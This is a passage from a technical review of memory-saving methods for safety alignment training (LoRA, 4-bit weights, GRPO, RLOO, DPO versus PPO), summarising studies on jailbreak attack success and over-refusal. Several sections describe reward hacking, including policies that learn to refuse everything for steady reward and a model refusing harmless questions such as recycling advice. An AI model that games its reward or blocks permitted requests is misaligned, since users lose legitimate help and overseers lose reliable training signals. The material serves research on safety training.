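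Sharing one adapter set between the policy and the critic saved less than 2 GB of model memory but made training highly unstable, and on Llama 7B it produced worse results than SFT.

Santacroce and colleagues never ran full PPO on these tasks, so their study can't show how much performance is lost by training only adapters. They also didn't report a separate safety score. One of the four datasets included conversations about harmlessness, and on that dataset LoRA-PPO scored 49.0 and SFT scored 48.4.

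### How close do adapters come to full training?

In *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization of RLHF*, Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) came closest to testing this directly with PPO. They trained LLaMA 7B with rank-8 adapters on the attention matrices only, which took two A100 cards instead of the eight that full training required. After about ten hours of training, a panel of language models preferred the model's answers to those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, 47.5% of the time. A publicly released model trained with full PPO on the same kind of data scored 46.7%, and the SFT model that both started from scored 37.0%.

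This was a loose comparison. Sun and colleagues lacked the hardware to run full PPO themselves, so they used a released model. Theirs trained for 100 steps, and the released model for the equivalent of 40. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review of the field, cites the result as a finding that LoRA can match or slightly outperform full training, but a comparison with one released model is weak evidence for that.

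Setup details affected the results more than the choice between the two methods did. When Sun and colleagues left the scaling factor $\alpha$ at its default of 1 instead of raising it to 64, the win rate fell by about 6 points, more than half of PPO's gain over SFT.

They also found that removing the KL penalty did no harm, with a win rate of 48.2%. They suggest that LoRA already restrains the policy by leaving most weights unchanged. Because the reference model takes no extra memory with LoRA, removing the penalty saves only one forward pass per response. It also looks risky for safety training, because a general win rate after 100 steps would not reveal reward hacking that appears later or only on harmful prompts.

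Better-controlled evidence comes from reinforcement learning on mathematics. Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama 3.1 8B with a critic-free method similar to GRPO and tuned the learning rate separately for each configuration. Even rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full training.

The study explains this by estimating how much information the rewards provide. A single reward at the end of a response provides roughly one bit, however long the response is. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each therefore provides about 320,000 bits, and a rank-1 adapter has roughly eight times that many parameters. The same reasoning should apply to safety rewards, since a graded score carries only a few more bits than a right-or-wrong mark.

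Rank 1 may be too small for PPO's critic. The Thinking Machines Lab experiments had no critic. A critic gets a target for every token, so it has much more to learn from each response.

The match with full training also depended on two settings. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full training, and the adapters had to cover the large feed-forward matrices, which hold most of a model's parameters. Adapters on the attention matrices alone, which Sun and colleagues used, did worse even with the same number of trained parameters. A Hugging Face guide, also titled *LoRA Without Regret*, explains how to reproduce the results with TRL, the company's open-source training library.

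Other work on mathematics is less favorable to LoRA. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025) reports average accuracy of 42.5% for standard LoRA and 44.9% for full training, and recommends modified forms of LoRA instead. *QeRL* (2025) reports that LoRA trailed full training by 3 points on a 7-billion-parameter model and by 8 points on a 3-billion-parameter one.

Raising the rank does not reliably close the gap. In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), LoRA trained with GRPO performed about equally well across low ranks but collapsed abruptly at high ones. Neither larger batches nor more responses per prompt prevented the collapse.

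### Four-bit weights, offloading and smaller reward models

With one shared base, the frozen weights take up most of the remaining memory. Quantization, here storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, shrinks an 8-billion-parameter base from 16 GB to about 6 GB. The base still takes more than 4 GB because each group of weights also needs a scaling factor, and software usually keeps the vocabulary tables in 16 bits.

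Generation speed depends on the 4-bit format. The common NF4 format, used in the QLoRA method, slows generation by a factor of 1.5 to 2 because the GPU has to look up each compressed weight's value before multiplying. *QeRL* uses Nvidia's newer NVFP4 format and reports generation more than 1.5 times as fast as with 16-bit weights. This needs recent hardware, and the software targets Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations, which came after the A100. The paper also reports using NVFP4 to train a 32-billion-parameter model with GRPO on a single 80 GB H100.

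The accuracy results come from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Qwen2.5-Instruct model | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before reinforcement learning, 16-bit | 61.2% | 76.3% |
| Full training, 16-bit | 84.4% | 91.2% |
| LoRA, 16-bit | 76.1% | 88.1% |
| LoRA, NF4 | 76.1% | 85.0% |
| LoRA, NVFP4 | 83.3% | 88.5% |
| LoRA, NVFP4 with extra noise | 83.7% | 90.8% |

NF4 scored 3 points below 16-bit LoRA on the larger model and matched it on the smaller one, while NVFP4 did better than 16-bit LoRA on both. The researchers' explanation for NVFP4's better results is that rounding errors flatten the policy's probabilities, so it tries a wider range of answers and finds more good ones. This is why they also tried adding noise on purpose.

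The benefit may not carry over to safety training, where a learned reward model scores the new answers. Such a model is least dependable on responses unlike its training data, whereas a mathematics checker reliably rejects bad answers.

A team that plans to release a 4-bit model has another reason to train in that format. *QATFactory* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics in 16 bits and reached an average of 52.1%, which fell to 48.1% after conversion to 4 bits. Training with 4-bit weights from the start gave 50.8%, and each step ran 1.23 times as fast. If conversion can lower a mathematics score by 4 points, it could also change how often a model refuses, so safety tests should use the converted model.

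With LoRA, offloading the optimizer data to the computer's main memory frees almost no GPU memory, because that data takes up only about 0.5 GB for a rank-16 adapter. A team that keeps four separate models can offload the idle ones instead. At 25 GB per second, a typical speed for the link between main memory and the GPU, a 16 GB model loads in about 0.6 seconds. PPO needs only a few such loads per step, because each model can process the whole batch before the next one takes its place.

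Offloading the policy while it generates would be far too slow. Reading the weights over that link would take 0.64 seconds per token instead of 8 milliseconds, so a 1,000-token response would take almost 11 minutes.

A smaller reward model saves memory only when the models don't share a base. In that case, replacing an 8-billion-parameter reward model with a 1-billion-parameter one frees 14 GB. With a shared base, a frozen rank-16 reward adapter adds less than 0.1 GB, while the small model would add 2 GB but still run faster.

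Researchers disagree about how much this reduces accuracy. OpenAI's reward model for InstructGPT was far smaller than its largest policy, but Kutalev and Markoff argue that the reward model should be at least as large as the policy. They draw an analogy with generative adversarial networks, which train an image generator against a second model that detects fakes, and which work better when the second model is the stronger one.

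Their measurements suggest that the data is a more pressing problem. They trained a reward model on responses from a mixture of other models, such as GPT-4 and Llama, and tested it on pairs of responses from the model they wanted to train. It agreed with human assessors 56% of the time, barely better than chance. A small team that downloads a public preference dataset could have the same problem with a reward model of any size.

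### Does training only adapters weaken safety?

Two studies from 2025 compare LoRA with full training on safety. Neither uses PPO.

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained three chat models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's training. It used either SFT on refusals or DPO on pairs of safe and harmful responses. Full training used the safety data alone or mixed with 12,000 general examples, while LoRA used only the safety data. Each cell below gives the attack success rate on the WildJailbreak test, then the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, both as percentages.

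| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 40.1 / 70.4 | 18.3 / 54.5 | 56.7 / 56.8 |
| SFT, full, safety data | 0.1 / 67.2 | 0.1 / 9.3 | 0.0 / 6.3 |
| SFT, full, mixed data | 16.3 / 68.8 | 15.3 / 63.4 | 29.4 / 55.5 |
| SFT, LoRA, safety data | 7.8 / 69.5 | 0.5 / 53.5 | 7.2 / 53.4 |
| DPO, full, safety data | 16.0 / 70.0 | 6.5 / 11.8 | 0.1 / 0.2 |
| DPO, full, mixed data | 30.0 / 70.5 | 21.2 / 55.0 | 37.2 / 53.0 |
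| DPO, LoRA, safety data | 29.4 / 70.2 | 11.2 / 54.4 | 40.0 / 55.1 |

With SFT, full training on safety data almost eliminated harmful answers but badly damaged two of the three models. Their MMLU scores fell far below the 25% expected from guessing, and when the researchers read the outputs, they found that the models often refused harmless instructions. LoRA kept most of the safety gain and nearly all of the knowledge. It also resisted jailbreaks better than full training on mixed data did, on all three models.

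The DPO results are less reassuring for LoRA. On Qwen, full training on safety data cut attack success to 16.0% and left general knowledge and conversation quality almost unchanged, but it lowered the score on a mathematics test by about 5 points. LoRA avoided that drop with the same data, but cut attack success only to 29.4%. On Llama, the LoRA model answered almost twice as many jailbreaks as the fully trained one, although full training sharply lowered the MMLU score.

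Mou and colleagues argue that LoRA interferes less with existing abilities because, in their analysis, its changes to the weights lie mostly in directions that the original model uses little. A simpler possible explanation is that LoRA changed the models less in these runs, in which case stopping full training earlier might have given a similar balance.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, offer some evidence against this. They used SFT on harmful questions paired with refusals to train three models that reason step by step, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. LoRA made the models about as safe as full training did, while keeping their scores in mathematics, science and programming close to the original models'. Tests after every pass through the data showed that full training reduced reasoning ability as it increased safety, so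 stopping it early did not match LoRA's result.

On the 14-billion-parameter model, a rank-1 adapter gave the best balance of safety and mathematics of any rank tested, and close to the best balance of safety and science. An even smaller adapter, applied to only one of the three feed-forward matrices in each of the 16 middle layers, did about as well on mathematics and science. By the formula above, it has roughly 300,000 trained parameters. The success of such small adapters fits earlier research in which a single direction in a model's internal activity largely controlled whether it refused.

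Xue and Mirzasoleiman also found that LoRA failed to give a good balance between safety and usefulness on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. In their theory, LoRA damages a model's other abilities when its rank is higher than the safety task needs, and complex abilities such as reasoning tolerate this better than simple ones. But this model was also much smaller than the others, which could explain the result equally well. Mou and colleagues successfully trained chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so being a chat model can't be the whole problem.

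These results carry over to PPO only in part. In both studies, LoRA helped mainly by protecting models from data that taught them only to refuse. That protection may matter less in PPO, because training can include harmless prompts, on which a good reward model penalizes refusals, and the KL penalty already discourages large changes. If LoRA also learns less from comparisons between responses, as the DPO results suggest, a policy trained with LoRA could answer more harmful requests than one trained in full.

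Over-refusal is the largest gap in the evidence. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested reasoning problems and plainly harmful questions without jailbreaks. A model could do well on both and still refuse harmless requests, such as explaining how to kill a Linux process.

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) does measure over-refusal, but for classifiers that decide whether a prompt is safe. In three of its four comparisons, LoRA classifiers flagged more harmless prompts than fully trained ones, by 8 to 20 percentage points. Repeated runs of the same setup typically differed by 9 to 20 points, so this is weak evidence. Training the LoRA classifier to give a reason with its verdict had a larger effect, cutting over-refusal from 66% to 29%.

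## What is gained and lost by removing the critic?

Removing the critic cuts the memory needed to hold the models when training an 8-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning from PPO's 288 GB to about 160 GB. But the policy has to generate several answers to each prompt, and a prompt provides no training signal when all of its answers get the same score. On safety tests, critic-free training has done much worse than offline methods in some cases and somewhat better in others, and much of the difference seems to come from the reward model and the data.

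### Several answers as a baseline

PPO needs the critic's forecast to tell whether a response did better or worse than expected. The policy can supply a similar baseline itself if it answers the same prompt several times. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others. GRPO compares it with the average of the whole group, then divides by the group's standard deviation. For $G$ responses with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the advantages are

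$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j, \qquad A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose the policy answers "How do I kill a Linux process?" four times. The first and last responses explain the command and get a reward of 1, while the other two refuse and get 0.

| Response | Reward | Mean of the other three | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
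| Explains | 1 | 0.33 | +0.67 | +1 |
| Refuses | 0 | 0.67 | −0.67 | −1 |
| Refuses | 0 | 0.67 | −0.67 | −1 |
| Explains | 1 | 0.33 | +0.67 | +1 |

Both methods make the explanations more likely and the refusals less likely. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that RLOO's advantage estimate is unbiased because its baseline leaves out the response being scored.

Dividing by the standard deviation matters more when a reward model gives graded scores. If the four rewards were 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, RLOO's advantages would shrink to ±0.007, but GRPO's would still be ±1. GRPO therefore weights a difference that may be noise in the reward model as heavily as a real one.

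Without a critic, every token in a response gets the same advantage instead of its own. If a response apologizes and then gives dangerous instructions, training penalizes the apology as much as the instructions.

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues that this loss of detail does little harm. PPO's safeguards were designed for systems that start from random weights, where noisy updates can be destructive. An SFT model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, so its updates are much less noisy. In the paper's PPO runs on Llama 7B, clipping applied less than 5% of the time, and removing it had no meaningful effect. The reward was highest when the advantage used the actual final score without blending in the critic's later forecasts. That run still had a learned baseline, so it doesn't show that the critic is unnecessary. RLOO's results are better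 evidence, because it had higher win rates than PPO and DPO on every combination of model and dataset tested, covering summarization and conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness.

These win rates measure general preference and include no separate safety score. They also depend on how well the researchers tuned PPO, and Xu and colleagues found that tuning can change PPO's results a great deal.

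### When every response scores the same

If all the rewards in a group are equal, both formulas give every response an advantage of zero. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, work out how often this happens when a response simply counts as safe or unsafe. If each response to a harmful prompt is safe with probability $p$, the chance that a group contains both kinds is

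$$P_{\text{mix}} = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

| Probability that a response is safe | 4 responses | 8 responses | 16 responses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 88% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 90% or 10% | 34% | 57% | 81% |
| 95% or 5% | 19% | 34% | 56% |
| 99% or 1% | 4% | 8% | 15% |

Once a model refuses 99% of the time, 92% of its groups of eight responses contain only refusals and provide no training signal, although generating and scoring them still takes compute. That waste is tolerable, since the model already behaves well on those prompts. But progress on the last 1% becomes slow, because the model makes only about one mistake per hundred responses.

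The opposite case is more serious. If a disguised request gets a harmful answer all eight times, the advantages are also zero, so GRPO gets the same training signal as from eight correct refusals. In a preliminary test by Chen and colleagues, half of the groups of eight were entirely unsafe. A critic would help somewhat, because its predictions are based partly on other prompts. If it predicted a higher score than the harmful answers received, PPO would make all eight less likely. But the critic still couldn't supply an example of a safe answer, and its effect would fade as its predicted scores fell.

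Over-refusal can persist in the same way. If a model declines a harmless question all eight times, the group has no helpful answer to reward. A model that refuses everything could stay that way, since neither harmful nor harmless prompts would produce a group with both refusals and answers.

Graded scores rarely tie exactly, but if all eight answers in a group are harmful, GRPO still gives a positive advantage to the ones the reward model scores highest.

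Chen and colleagues also show that an entropy bonus, a term that rewards varied outputs, can make matters worse. When the advantages are zero, only the bonus and the KL penalty still act on the policy. If the two have equal weights, as in their experiments, the best policy takes the square root of each response's original probability and rescales the results to sum to one. Two harmful answers with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would move to 0.75 and 0.25, so the model would give more varied harmful answers without becoming any safer. A team can avoid this effect by leaving out the bonus.

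### Less memory, more generation

Removing the critic saves arithmetic as well as memory. By the earlier count, scoring and updating on $T$ tokens takes $20PT$ operations with a critic and $12PT$ without one. But if PPO generates one response per prompt and GRPO generates four, GRPO needs $48PT$ operations for the same prompts, plus four times as much generation.

A team can avoid GRPO's extra generation by using fewer prompts. A batch of 512 responses could come from 512 prompts with PPO or from 128 prompts with GRPO. Each batch then has less variety, which may matter for safety because harmful requests take so many forms. Some PPO runs already generate several responses per prompt. Li and colleagues generated eight, and the critic took about a third of each training step, so removing it would have saved that time with no extra generation.

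Removing the critic saves almost no memory when using LoRA with one shared base model, because a rank-16 critic adapter takes only 0.7 GB. A team with this setup would drop the critic to save time and to have one fewer model that can train badly.

### Safety has no answer checker

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* describes GRPO as needing no estimated reward model. That is true only for tasks where answers can be checked automatically, so safety training still needs a reward model or a paid judge.

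A reward model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 GB of memory, while a small classifier takes less than 1 GB. With a paid judge, the cost grows with the number of responses. Chen and colleagues generated 72 responses in each of 4,500 steps, or 324,000 in total. At a tenth of a cent each, judging them would cost \$324 per run.

The reward model's quality is the more important limit, because a weak reward model makes reward hacking more likely. If it gives a polite refusal a fairly good score on any prompt, the policy can easily get a steady reward by refusing everything.

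### GRPO with a small reward model

In *f-GRPO & Beyond*, Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026) report what looks like this kind of reward hacking. They trained the pretrained-only versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using rank-64 LoRA on a single H200 card. For GRPO, the policy generated four responses per prompt. The reward model, trained on preference data from Anthropic and OpenAI, was a version of DeBERTa, a small language model often used for classification.

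The offline methods used a fixed dataset from *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. For harmful prompts, the preferred response is a stock refusal and the rejected one is harmful text from another model. For harmless prompts, the preferred response is a good answer and the rejected one is the same stock refusal.

The table compares GRPO with DPO and with binary classifier optimization (BCO), an offline method that learns from responses individually marked good or bad. Attack success is measured on AdvBench, with optimized attack strings added to the prompts, and on SALAD. Robustness averages four scores: resistance to attack on each test, accuracy at recognizing toxic text, and how clearly the model internally separates harmful from harmless prompts. Utility averages tests of knowledge, instruction following and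 reasoning.

| Model and method | Robustness | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, SALAD | Utility |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 7B, DPO | 37.5 | 37.2% | 78.9% | 47.9 |
| 7B, BCO | 59.0 | 14.3% | 45.0% | 48.2 |
| 7B, GRPO | 32.1 | 62.2% | 66.5% | 44.3 |
| 1.5B, DPO | 27.6 | 86.0% | 62.3% | 33.1 |
| 1.5B, BCO | 55.9 | 30.1% | 35.1% | 32.7 |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 12.3 | 98.0% | 96.6% | 21.3 |

On the 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO had the lowest robustness of the three, although it resisted the SALAD attacks better than DPO. On the smaller model it failed almost completely, scoring 2.5% for following instructions, compared with 35.7% for DPO. Haldar and colleagues describe the result as blanket refusal. For example, when asked how recycling could reduce a carbon footprint, the model responded that it could not provide guidance "that violates human rights".

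Blanket refusal is hard to reconcile with a 98% attack success rate. The attack strings might have broken through the refusals on AdvBench, or the test might have counted the model's refusals as successful attacks because they lacked familiar refusal phrases. Haldar and colleagues give examples of over-refusal but no rate, so its extent is unclear.

Their remedy is a hybrid loss that adds the offline data back:

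$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{offline}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{on-policy}}, \qquad \lambda = \tfrac12.$$

Both parts use $s(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, which is positive when training has made response $y$ more likely. In one version, the offline loss for a preferred response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$ is

$$-s(y_c) + s(y_r) + \tfrac14 s(y_r)^2.$$

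This raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one until $s(y_r)$ reaches −2. The on-policy part, which Haldar and colleagues call f-GRPO, does much the same with the policy's own responses. It treats those with above-average rewards as preferred and the rest as rejected. The researchers tried six versions, each based on a different measure of the distance between two probability distributions. The averages over all six are:

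| Training | 7B robustness | 7B utility | 1.5B robustness | 1.5B utility |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| f-GRPO only | 45.6 | 44.6 | 29.1 | 30.9 |
| Hybrid | 72.0 | 47.7 | 62.0 | 32.4 |
| Offline only | 68.4 | 48.1 | 63.6 | 33.1 |

The hybrid loss recovered a lot of robustness, but the offline part alone did nearly as well on the larger model and slightly better on the smaller one. For a small team, a 3.6-point gain at 7 billion parameters may not justify generating and scoring responses.

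### How far does the reward model explain the failure?

The weak reward model can't be the whole explanation. With the same reward model, the best version of f-GRPO reached a robustness of 65.8 on the 7-billion-parameter model and cut attack success to 1.5% on AdvBench and 17.0% on SALAD. The reward model's scores were therefore informative enough to stop most attacks. However, this was the best of six versions, and it reached a robustness of only 23.2 on the smaller model. It also followed instructions less well than GRPO, so some of its robustness may have come from refusing more requests.

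The offline methods' training data also included thousands of examples in which refusing a harmless request was the wrong answer, while GRPO's included none. The offline data contained good answers as well, which matters for a pretrained-only model that hasn't yet learned to answer questions reliably. Without an SFT stage, the GRPO model had to learn from one small model's scores how to answer, how to refuse and when to do each. With four responses per prompt, many groups also had little real difference between responses to learn from.

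A run with a stronger reward model, or one that began with SFT on the preferred answers, would help separate these causes. Haldar and colleagues report neither, and they didn't run PPO, which would have optimized the same flawed scores and might have failed too. Their results are a good reason to avoid this combination of starting model, data and reward model, but they provide little evidence about the effect of removing the critic.

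### Reinforcement learning or imitation for reasoning models?

Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, offer a better test because they can already follow instructions. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on the same prompts from STAR-1, a safety dataset of about 1,000 examples. An 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses during reinforcement learning.

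REINFORCE++ has no critic and normalizes advantages across the whole batch, so a prompt with uniformly harmful answers can still produce a training signal when other prompts score better. In the table, AttaQ is a safety score from 0 to 1, and AIR-Bench is the share of risky prompts the model refused. GPQA-Diamond tests graduate-level science, and AIME 2024 is a mathematics contest.

| Model and training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2024 |
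|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.2% | 46.3% |
| + SFT | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.5% | 46.9% |
| + reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.7% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.5% | 74.2% |
| + SFT | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.8% | 74.7% |
| + reinforcement learning | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.3% | 75.2% |

Reinforcement learning made both models safer than SFT did on both tests, and it preserved reasoning about as well or better. Its advantage on AIR-Bench was modest, at 7 percentage points. The choice of SFT dataset mattered much more. On Qwen3-8B, training on STAR-1 raised the AIR-Bench score from 0.40 to 0.51, while training on SafeChain, another public dataset, lowered it to 0.29.

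SFT's results also depended on how well the data matched the model. STAR-1's responses came from DeepSeek-R1, and SFT on them raised the AttaQ score by 0.39 for the DeepSeek-based model but by only 0.02 for Granite 4.0 Tiny, an IBM model. Reinforcement learning needs no example responses, which helps a team that has no dataset well matched to its model. But its reward model brings in outside information, so the comparison isn't purely between algorithms.

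Neither safety test would detect over-refusal. AIR-Bench counts refusals as successes, and Jia and colleagues scored AttaQ with a DeBERTa reward model, the same type that Haldar and colleagues used for training.

Chen and colleagues measured over-refusal using harmless prompts from XSTest. They trained four reasoning models with LoRA on two of the attention matrices, generated eight responses per prompt, and used an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Their paper's main safety average combines harmful answers with over-refusal. The table shows the two separately as percentages, with the average rate of harmful answers on three tests first and the over-refusal rate second.

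| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 29.8 / 0.8 | 26.0 / 0.4 | 57.9 / 1.2 | 52.0 / 0.4 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 24.9 / 6.8 | 18.3 / 6.8 | 49.9 / 2.4 | 14.1 / 12.0 |
| GRPO | 33.0 / 0.8 | 20.0 / 2.0 | 30.8 / 6.4 | 13.0 / 25.6 |
| Beacon | 1.9 / 1.2 | 2.1 / 1.2 | 21.5 / 0.4 | 8.2 / 0.4 |

SFT produced fewer harmful answers than GRPO on the Qwen3 models, and GRPO produced fewer on the DeepSeek models. On all four models, the method with fewer harmful answers also refused more harmless prompts. Much of the difference may therefore be in how readily the models refuse, with neither method clearly better at teaching them to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. On Qwen3-4B, GRPO increased harmful answers, mainly because the rate on one test rose from 8% to 32%.

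Chen and colleagues' method, Beacon, keeps GRPO but adds an imitation loss on a safe example response for each harmful prompt, so the model can still learn when all eight of its own responses are unsafe. For harmless prompts, the reward also accounts for usefulness and honesty, and an extra KL penalty keeps the policy close to its original behaviour. In tests on Qwen3-8B, adding imitation without these protections raised over-refusal from 10.2% to 14.4%, while the complete method reduced it to 1.2%.

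The example responses probably account for much of Beacon's advantage on the Qwen3 models. They came from the training data of ThinkSafe, an SFT method that achieved most of Beacon's safety gain on those two models without reinforcement learning. Three existing methods that adjust GRPO's advantages without adding safe examples did no better than ordinary GRPO on Qwen3-8B. Running SFT before GRPO, which needs no new algorithm, lowered harmful answers from 20.0% to 16.1% with little change in over-refusal.

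Harder prompts can also restore the signal. *DACE* (2026) uses GRPO to train a defender against an attacker that keeps changing its harmful requests. In 23 of 27 comparisons, attacks succeeded less often than with MAGIC, an earlier attacker-defender method, and there was little change in how often the defender answered harmless requests. New attacks should produce more of the mixed groups that GRPO needs, because the defender hasn't yet learned to refuse them reliably. However, fully training a separate attacker the same size as the defender takes as much memory as the critic did.

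## What does DPO save, and what does it lose in safety?

DPO removes the reward model, the critic and all text generation from training. For an 8-billion-parameter model, that cuts the memory needed to hold the models from PPO's 288 GB to 128 GB. In the most direct safety comparison, which was run on a model from 2023, plain DPO was far less safe than PPO. Better data and a better starting model recovered most of the safety, but the resulting model was much less helpful than PPO's.

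### From PPO's objective to a loss on pairs

DPO starts from the objective that PPO maximises, the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. For any one prompt, this objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The best policy, $\pi^*$, multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results to sum to one. This policy is best because the objective equals $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Only the second term depends on the policy, and it reaches its maximum, zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$.

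Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. DPO gets around this by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for both responses in a preference pair, so it cancels in the reward model's pairwise loss, which depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Putting the policy in place of $\pi^*$ turns that loss into one for the policy itself:

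$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right).$$

The quantity in brackets is the margin, which measures how much more the probability of the chosen response $y_c$ has risen during training than that of the rejected response $y_r$.

Take the earlier pair about breaking into a neighbour's house, with the refusal chosen and the list of tools rejected. With $\beta = 0.1$ and invented log-probabilities, the calculation goes like this:

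| | Refusal | List of tools |
|---|---:|---:|
| Log-probability, reference model | −20 | −14 |
| Log-probability, policy after some training | −17 | −24 |
| Change × 0.1 | +0.3 | −1.0 |

The margin is 0.3 − (−1.0) = 1.3, and the loss is 0.24. At the start of training, when the policy and the reference model were identical, the margin was 0 and the loss was 0.69. The size of each update is proportional to $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which has fallen from 0.50 to 0.21, so the pair now has less influence on training.

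### What leaves memory

The DPO loss uses only two log-probabilities per pair from the reference model, so a team can compute them in advance and unload the model. For 27,000 pairs, they store 54,000 numbers, or about 0.2 MB. The team can reuse these numbers for every pass through the data and every value of $\beta$, as long as the starting weights, prompt format and maximum length stay the same. With LoRA, precomputing saves time but hardly any memory, because switching off the adapters already recovers the reference model.

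DPO also needs less computation. By the earlier count, it takes $8PT$ operations, $6PT$ to update the policy and $2PT$ to run the reference model, where $T$ includes the tokens of both responses. PPO takes $20PT$, and it also has to generate the responses.

### Why the same optimum can give different models

PPO and DPO have the same optimum in theory, but a preference dataset contains only a few responses to each prompt, and the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of those responses. In the example above, a policy with log-probabilities of −23 for the refusal and −30 for the tools would have the same margin of 1.3 and the same loss, even though the refusal would be 20 times less probable than before training. The lost probability has to go to other responses, and the loss doesn't determine which ones.

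Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, observed this when they trained Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, with DPO. The preferred responses became markedly less probable. PPO has some protection against this because it is on-policy, so the reward model and KL penalty apply to whatever responses gain probability.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the problem with three possible responses and a dataset containing one pair, in which $y_1$ is better than $y_2$.

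| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy with the lowest possible DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$. This is zero whenever $b = 0$, even if $a$ is small. A policy can therefore give 90% of its probability to $y_3$, a response absent from the data, and still have zero loss. PPO's optimal policy gives $y_3$ zero probability whatever its reward, because the reference policy gives it zero probability.

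That last step assumes the reference model gives $y_3$ zero probability, but real language models give every response some probability, however small. Suppose the reference model gives $y_3$ a probability of 0.01 and the other two 0.495 each. PPO could then also end up with 90% on $y_3$ if its reward model scored $y_3$ higher than $y_1$ by $6.1\beta$, or 0.61 points when $\beta = 0.1$. A reward model could easily make an error that large about a response unlike its training data. The counterexample therefore doesn't prove that PPO avoids this failure in practice.

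It also does not show that DPO training would find the bad policy. If each response had its own adjustable score, gradient descent would raise the score of $y_1$, lower that of $y_2$ and leave that of $y_3$ unchanged, so the policy would end up close to PPO's. The danger comes from shared weights, because an update meant for one response also changes the probabilities of others.

A small experiment by Xu and colleagues provides better evidence. They trained small neural networks on eight prompts with eight possible responses each, using preference pairs that covered only some of the responses. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some uncovered responses, but PPO still learned the best policy, which the researchers attribute to the KL penalty. In a much larger test on programming contests, a 34-billion-parameter model solved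 no problems after one pass of DPO and often wrote meaningless code.

### When the starting model strongly prefers the harmful answer

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods are equivalent only under a condition on the reference model. Let $\delta$ be the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, so that a positive value means the model prefers the chosen response. From the formula for the best policy,

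$$\delta^* = \delta_{\mathrm{ref}} + \frac{r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)}{\beta}.$$

Their proof requires $\delta^*$ to be positive for every pair. Suppose the reference model is far more likely to give a harmful answer than a refusal, with $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}} = -12$. If the refusal's reward is 1 point higher and $\beta$ is 0.1, then $\delta^* = -12 + 10 = -2$. The supposedly best policy would still be about seven times as likely to give the harmful answer as the refusal.

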